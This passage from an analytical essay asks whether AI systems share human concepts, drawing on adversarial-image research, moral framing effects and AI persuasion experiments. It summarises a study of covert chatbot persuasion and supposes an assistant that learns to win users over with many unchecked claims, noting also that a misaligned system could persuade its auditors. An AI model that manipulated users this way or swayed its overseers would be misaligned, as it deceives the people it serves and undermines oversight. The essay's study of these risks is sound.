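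So nearly all of the apparent effect came from leaving out trials. The remaining two points are statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.007), but not in a model that allows for differences between participants and between questions (p = 0.087). According to Falandays and Spivey, Pärnamets and colleagues still found an effect with all trials included, though a smaller one. *The Power of Attention* reports a similar bias among 116 people, but selection problems limited its conclusions. At most, well-timed interruptions seem to change a few verdicts on questions where people are close to undecided.

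### Open and covert persuasion

Persuasion by language models is a far more powerful influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and who could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

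| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 13.9 points |

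In a separate experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model increased it by about 21 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

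These participants had agreed to a conversation about a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

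The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points from the open conversation.

Low exposure accounts for some of this difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to get people talking about money, basic income never came up for 40% of the covert group. If the covert messages affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. But even those people mostly saw only a few passing remarks over weeks, whereas the open conversation was entirely about basic income and the researchers measured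 its effect straight afterwards. The experiment therefore shows how seldom an opportunity for covert argument arises, but doesn't establish whether people could resist a covert argument as long as the open one. The lack of opportunity may be one reason why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign outside experiments of the persuasive power that models have in them.

### Why being persuaded is not a shortcut effect

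The 21 points should not be counted among human adversarial failures. Simon's (2026) *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Someone who comes to support a basic income because they learn it would keep their neighbours out of poverty is responding to something that would help to make the policy right, whereas a shortcut only predicts the right answer. A person who understands well what makes policies just *should* change their mind when they learn of such a consideration. Premise 1 of the brittleness argument does not apply either, because the new information may change which answer the person has most reason to give.

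Someone who changes their view because they believe an invented statistic about poverty has still treated poverty as relevant. Their error is factual, and whoever invented the statistic is mainly at fault.

Some of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may work through shortcuts. Across kinds of persuader, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. They may have weighed each extra claim as another consideration, or they may have taken a shortcut and treated a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, whatever it contained. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these two explanations. An experimenter could try to separate them by keeping the main arguments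 fixed and adding true but irrelevant facts.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a clearer case of influence that has little to do with reasons. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed to be either a person or a chatbot. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. They apparently argued less because they thought the chatbot could not change its mind, but a partner's ability to change its mind has no bearing on the best time to exercise.

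### Whether humanlike flaws are acceptable

Some people conclude that because humans are fallible, an AI system with the same weaknesses would be good enough. Their best argument is that if a tired official would otherwise make a decision, a system that errs as often and as badly does no more harm, and insisting on a flawless system could leave worse judges in charge. This argument is sound for routine decisions, provided that the official and the system make similarly serious errors.

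In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of the adversarial examples that affect machine learning, and warns that even "aligned" AI systems, which try to do what people want, could trigger them by accident. In another post, quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, Dai compares a person to a badly designed AI that has passed tests only "for a very narrow distribution of inputs". On this view, people's decency in ordinary situations is weak evidence of how they would behave when something is searching for their errors, just as a network's high score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that it can resist adversarial images.

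An AI assistant can learn to exploit a weakness in its users' judgment without any malice. Suppose it learns from their reactions which answers they find convincing. If people respond to the number of claims and cannot tell which are accurate, the assistant may learn to produce many claims with little regard for their truth, and its users will report that they are satisfied. The same weakness matters when people supervise AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could persuade the people who audit it.

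The evidence for Dai's worry is still indirect. The strongest effects on people in these experiments came from open argument, rigged rewards or visible changes to pictures, and nobody has found a string of words that reliably makes people approve of something they would otherwise abhor. People can also take time over a decision or ask a friend. But nobody has run a powerful search for ways to subvert human values, so we would expect not to have seen them fail like this whether or not the weakness exists.

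Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival, partly because she doubts that a small error in what a system has learned about human values must lead to disaster. For example, image generators learn what a face is from examples alone, and the faces they draw usually have noses. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that objections like Grace's either have replies in existing work or disappear when the case for risk is stated slightly differently. For learned concepts, the restated worry is that a system may draw typical faces well and still go badly wrong when it optimises for whatever its concept of a face scores highest.

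Experiments with images support this worry for ordinary networks, where the image labelled "volcano" with most confidence may be an orange curve. Robust networks do better. When Gaziv and colleagues used them to make pictures of animals from random noise, people usually picked the intended animal, although many of the pictures were unconvincing. Better training can evidently make a concept withstand more optimisation, but it had not made the concept reliable under unlimited optimisation.

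The disagreement depends partly on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a system scores possible plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The best-scoring of 100 plans will have a true value about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best-scoring of a million about 3.4. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, but a longer search still finds better plans. This case favours Grace. Suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 is worthless but an error gives it the highest score. A search through 100 plans will usually miss such plans, and a search through a million will almost certainly choose one. Adversarial images are a reason to take this second possibility seriously, because they are rare among natural pictures but easy for an optimiser to find.

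Grace's side also argues that a system need not search for whatever scores highest. People who value a friendship do not look for the plan that would most strongly trigger the feeling of friendship, and they would think it mad to prefer a drug that did so to an actual friend. A system that cared about people's welfare, and knew that its own judgment could be fooled, would have a reason to avoid plans that looked good only because they fooled it. It is hard to build a system that reliably behaves like this, especially if training rewards high scores.

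"No worse than a person" can be a fair standard for a system that answers a few questions a day, but a poor one for a system whose judgments guide a search through millions of plans. Human judgment has never had to withstand a search like that. People also make different errors, so a colleague may catch what the first person missed, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to approve the same bad plan.

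## Whether brittleness can show that a concept is not humanlike

Premise 2 of the brittleness argument says that a system with the human concept would not change its verdict under a perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If this means it would never do so, the premise is false. In one comparison, 52% of the time, people who know what a cat is chose the copy of a photograph that an attack favoured. Academics, including philosophers, rated diverting a boxcar a full point worse on a seven-point scale when they judged it after other cases. A defender can weaken the premise in several ways, but a system can satisfy one version and fail another.

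### Weaker versions of premise 2

The most natural way to relax the standard is to allow that someone with the concept might change their verdict a little, but much less than the network does. At the faintest setting, the attack that Veerabadran and colleagues used moved people's choices by 2 percentage points and a network's by about 35. Ordinary networks clearly fail this relaxed standard, even if the limits of the eye explain part of the gap. But "a little" has to mean "about as much as people do on the same items", because people would exceed any small fixed limit. The two wordings of the disease problem produced a difference of 50 points between groups.

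Shifts of the same size can also go in opposite directions. When Saim and Jiang added a negative emotion to descriptions of behaviour, GPT-5.1's average rating fell by 0.24 points, while the average of four human annotators rose by 0.25. Four annotators who disagreed among themselves are too few to prove anything about people in general, but the example shows why a premise about the size of shifts should be paired with one about their direction. Robust networks match people well on direction. When Gaziv and colleagues used one to steer pictures towards a particular animal, people named that animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

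Systems that respond in the same direction may still disagree about where one category ends and another begins. Reznik and colleagues made images to divide robust networks. On these images, two people agreed 81.3% of the time, a person and a network not used to make them agreed 67.3% of the time, and two such networks agreed 67.2% of the time. If the networks shared a nonhuman concept of a lion, they should agree with one another more than with people, but they did not. Each network seems to have its own oddities. The images probably exaggerate the disagreement between networks, since the researchers chose them because they divide networks of this kind.

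In another version, someone who has the concept would keep their verdict when nothing hinders them. This suits vision well, since people who could take their time naming a single image made few errors even at epsilon 16, where networks largely change their answer. It suits moral judgment less well, because philosophers who had to wait 15 seconds before answering were as susceptible to wording and order as everyone else. Nobody has identified conditions in which people are free of framing effects.

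Finally, someone with the concept might change their verdict but correct it on noticing the inconsistency. People only partly meet this standard. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies when they saw equivalent cases side by side, and 38% when they judged the cases separately again. A model that corrected half of its inconsistencies would therefore do about as well as people. The nearest evidence about models is that turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning changed its average shifts by at most 1.5 points, but extra reasoning is more like the philosophers' pause than like seeing both cases at once. A fairer test would show a model both cases together and compare its correction rate with the human one.

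### Weighing the evidence as likelihoods

All these versions describe what people usually do. The most a defender can claim, then, is that a system with the human concept would *probably* not behave in a certain way, and the argument is no longer a proof. It becomes a matter of likelihoods. A finding counts against a shared concept only if it is less probable given that the system has the concept than given that it lacks it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

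odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | shared concept) / P(finding | no shared concept)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a system shares a human concept, and researchers then find a perturbation that changes its verdict. If the probability of finding one is 0.9 when the system shares the concept and 1.0 when it does not, the odds of a shared concept fall from 1 to 0.9. The probability falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The change is small because researchers would find such a perturbation for nearly every system.

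Theory supports making the 0.9 so high. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument that any classifier, human or machine, must be vulnerable to some adversarial images if its inputs have many dimensions and it makes any mistakes on noisy or naturally varied pictures, as people do. The argument does not imply that people and machines are vulnerable to the *same* images. The 1.0 is a simplification, because a program that gives the same answer to every input lacks the concept but never changes its answer.

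Now suppose researchers find, more specifically, that the system's verdict changes far more than people's under the same conditions. Say the probability of this finding is 0.1 if the system shares the human concept and 0.6 if it doesn't. The odds that it shares the concept then fall from 1 to 1/6, and the probability falls from 50% to 1/7, or about 14%.

The finding that a system's verdict changes far more than people's already includes the finding that it changes, so multiplying 0.9 by 1/6 to reach a probability of about 13% counts the same evidence twice. Starting with the change and then adding the excess also gives 1/6, provided the second ratio is calculated only among systems whose verdict changes. Among those systems, the probability of an excess is 0.1/0.9 with the concept and 0.6/1.0 without it, a ratio of about 0.185, and 0.9 × 0.185 is about 1/6.

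The mistake changes the result by only one percentage point here, but it can grow. Someone who read ten papers, each reporting another attack that fooled the same network, and multiplied by 0.9 each time would arrive at 26%, even though the last nine papers added little to the first.

Real numbers for the ratio are harder to get, because they require estimates of how probable the finding is both with the concept and without it. The human baseline helps with the first estimate, because people have the concept. The second requires systems that are known to lack it, such as the network in Geirhos and colleagues' example that told stars from moons by their position. Researchers could plant shortcuts like this in many networks and record how often those networks fail the test.

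The calculation also shows that passing a test can raise the probability of a shared concept only if failing it would have lowered that probability. With the same invented numbers, if a system turned out to be no more brittle than people, the odds of a shared concept would be 0.9/0.4, and the probability would rise to 69%.

### Performance and competence

The 0.1 in the example assumes a fair test. If something about the test would make even a system with the concept fail, the true figure is higher and the failure is weaker evidence that the system lacks the concept. We cannot tell from a failure alone whether the system lacks the concept (a failure of competence) or has it but did not apply it correctly (a failure of performance). English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the verb, whereas those who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lack the knowledge.

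Firestone draws three rules for comparing people with machines from experiments in vision. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as a simulated retina, or give people the limits of machines, such as a fixed list of labels. Where neither makes sense, they can give each the version of the task that suits it. Firestone's example of the third rule is a study of how well people and networks recognise objects from small patches of a photograph, using patches chosen through experiments on people. People's accuracy collapsed once a patch shrank past a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that only people rely on discrete parts of an object. When another team found the critical patches for a network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

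Firestone thinks the sudden collapse that both people and networks show matters more than the fact that they need different patches. That is reasonable if the question is whether they process images similarly, but the shared collapse is weaker evidence that they share a concept, because having a concept includes treating the right features as relevant, and here the features differ.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a machine has knowledge in the human sense. They call the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". For example, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "every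 child has studied" or "every child have studied". Models often did worse on such questions than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, so a model can track grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

Conditions can also differ unintentionally between people and models. In one experiment, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Processing time can matter too. One model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for their glow sticks because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more, much as a person may need a second look.

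Millière and Rathkopf also describe an opposite mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a successful system because it does not work as people do. A model that adds by a method no person uses can still add, as long as the method works for new sums, which a table of memorised sums would not. They expect critics to object that the human way must be the standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to begin the search, but that a system can be competent without sharing them.

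This is a good defence of the claim that a machine can be competent. It gives less support to the claim that the machine's concepts are humanlike, which Millière and Rathkopf do not set out to defend. Arithmetic determines which sums are right, so two very different methods can be checked against the same answers. There is no agreed set of correct answers for a concept such as cruelty, so people can trust a system that works differently from them only if it agrees with them about new cases.

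### What would count against competence

Critics may object that a network's defenders can excuse any failure by appealing to competence and blaming the format, the input or the lack of time. The objection is justified when nobody tests the excuse, but the failure is still evidence against a shared concept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the test is unfair, and that an unfair test makes any system fail 80% of the time. The probability of failure is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 with the concept and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 without it. A failure lowers the probability of a shared concept from 50% to about 27%, compared with 14% if the test were known to be fair. The probability would stay at 50% only if the test were certainly unfair.

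A failure is much stronger evidence against a humanlike concept when it persists after the limitation that might have excused it is removed, as the chimpanzee's failure to acquire grammar did. Firestone's example from machine vision is a study that trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Sharper eyesight cannot explain the human advantage, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can learn a similar distinction. The networks date from 2018, so the result is evidence about their design, not about machines in general.

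It also matters where a failure comes from. According to Millière and Rathkopf, a task demand is merely auxiliary if the failure it causes arises in parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal success. In Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment, a network that could learn from little besides adversarial perturbations still classified 63.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. The features that an attack exploits therefore help produce an ordinary network's success and are part of its ability, so by this criterion its errors on adversarial images are not mere slips. By contrast, a language model may reverse its choice in a dilemma when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" because it tends to pick one letter, and that tendency may have nothing to do with how it judges whom to save.

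Another warning sign is a pattern of errors that people never show. An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that misunderstands the concept in some other way could pass the same exam. It reports high rates of this hidden misunderstanding across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and finds that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea.

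A system can also fail by keeping a label that no longer fits. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes an attack that drastically changes a picture without changing the label a network gives it. On small pictures from CIFAR-10, the network kept the correct label every time, with almost complete confidence, even when the objects had turned into coloured noise. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of these pictures, and a pilot study with five people also found a large gap between the attacked network and the participants. Training the network to resist ordinary attacks did not help.

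The people could answer "cannot tell", but the network had to choose one of ten labels. That explains why it gave a label, but not why it was so confident in that one. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so the attacked pictures must still have contained something that a network could use.

Researchers have to make the same allowances for errors by humans and by models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that it is common to attribute human failures to limited memory or attention, and suggests that some errors by models may deserve the same treatment. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers the alternative, that human errors reveal more about human competence than linguists usually assume. If so, human errors under matched conditions should also count as evidence about competence. Either policy is defensible,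 but a critic who excuses a philosopher's order effect as a slip cannot consistently take a model's as proof that it does not understand wrongness.

### Idealised people and features that people cannot see

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics of neural networks compare a machine at its worst with an idealised person who reasons calmly and is never swayed by anything irrelevant. Experimenters in comparative psychology made a similar mistake when they tested children in the lap of a familiar caregiver and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the setting helped the children.

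The evidence on framing effects supports Buckner and defeats the version of premise 2 that says verdicts never change. It doesn't answer a comparison that includes a measured human baseline, because a measurement such as the 2 points by which the faintest perturbations moved people is not an idealisation. Buckner also relied on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess a network's labels for meaningless patterns "with high accuracy", but people's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, barely above chance, when Dujmović and colleagues chose the alternative labels.

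More ambitiously, Buckner argues that the network may not be wrong about adversarial images. If the features it detects predict what is in a picture, people may miss them only because their senses are not sharp enough. On this view, detecting such features should not count against a network's intelligence, just as seeing what others missed in the equations of gravity did not count against Einstein's.

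This works against the charge that the network is stupid, but a system that sorts pictures by features nobody can see might still have a different category from ours. Suppose a doctor learns that a faint pattern on a scan predicts cancer. The doctor can use the pattern without acquiring a new concept of cancer, because it is only a sign, and a biopsy can overrule it. When an ordinary network calls an altered panda a gibbon, the faint pattern outweighs the panda's visible features. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly say that both the object and the perturbation can influence people and networks, but that the object determines people's answers while the perturbation determines the networks'. The network therefore looks nonhuman more because of the weight it gives to the invisible feature than because it uses one.

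In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner also considers whether some of these features are artefacts, which are patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a bright light can leave a flare in a photograph. The flare is a good clue to where the light is, but it is not an object in the scene. If non-robust features are like this, a network's reliance on them may reflect how it processes images and show little about what it takes a panda to be.

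People have perceptual artefacts too, such as the two-tabletops illusion, in which identical shapes appear to have different lengths. Nobody infers that people lack the concept of length, because they accept a ruler's measurement even while the illusion persists. A standard image classifier has no comparable way to check its judgment. A more direct test of a system's concept than counting how often an attack succeeds would be to give it several ways to examine the same picture and see whether it relies on the better one.

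### From cats to wrongness

Most of the evidence about nonhuman features comes from images, so it supports conclusions about moral concepts only to the extent that the cause is the same in both. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps prediction, including shortcuts, whether a system learns from images, from people's moral verdicts, or from text that contains those verdicts. The vision results are therefore a reason to expect shortcuts in moral judgment and to test for them.

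A faint perturbation moved a network by 35 points, but we can't use that figure to predict how far a new wording will move a language model. Faint perturbations are hard to see, while every changed word in a dilemma is visible and may alter its meaning. Language models also learn from descriptions, stories and arguments, not just labels. We also can't use the human figures for images to predict how far wording will move people's moral judgments, because people resist adversarial images largely by seeing the object, and moral cases offer no equally clear evidence.

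Another obstacle is that moral cases have no agreed labels. Researchers can avoid needing them by comparing verdicts on equivalent descriptions. They could also apply Reznik and colleagues' comparison to dilemmas, testing whether a network agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

Rates of agreement between a program and people need careful interpretation. Suppose 60% of people think an act wrong and 40% think it permissible. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so it would seem more human than people are, even if it only copied an opinion poll. On an evenly divided question, every answer agrees with half of the population, so the comparison is useless. Disagreement is more informative where people's responses follow a clear pattern. For example,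 in Schröder and colleagues' study, people turned against a campaign to free prisoners once the prisoners were described as "rightfully convicted", while GPT-4o mini's responses hardly changed.

In ethics, unlike in vision, disagreement is also weak evidence that two parties have different concepts. Someone who regularly calls cats dogs does not have the concept of a cat. But a person who thinks eating meat is wrong and a person who thinks it is permissible can both have the concept of wrongness, and if they did not share it, they would be talking past each other. Two parties who share a moral concept are therefore still quite likely to reach different verdicts.

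The considerations a system treats as relevant may be better evidence of whether its concept is humanlike. People who share the concept of wrongness can weigh harm against consent differently, but they should regard both as relevant and the letter labeling an answer option as irrelevant. Andow's experiments suggest that judgments of relevance may be more stable than verdicts, though some participants did not count causing a bystander's death against an action.

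Researchers also have to decide what the human concept is. Buckner warns that they can construe a competence in different ways, "inviting evaluative differences to masquerade as empirical ones". For example, some critics hold that a system has "real" learning only if it can formally demonstrate what it has learned, which implies that children do not really learn to walk. Moral concepts are especially open to this problem. If the human concept of wrongness is whatever guides people's everyday verdicts, a model that reproduces their framing effects more plausibly has it than a model that resists them. The reverse is true if the concept is whatever would guide their verdicts once they had corrected their inconsistencies. A researcher who does not choose between these standards before running the test can reach either conclusion from the same data.
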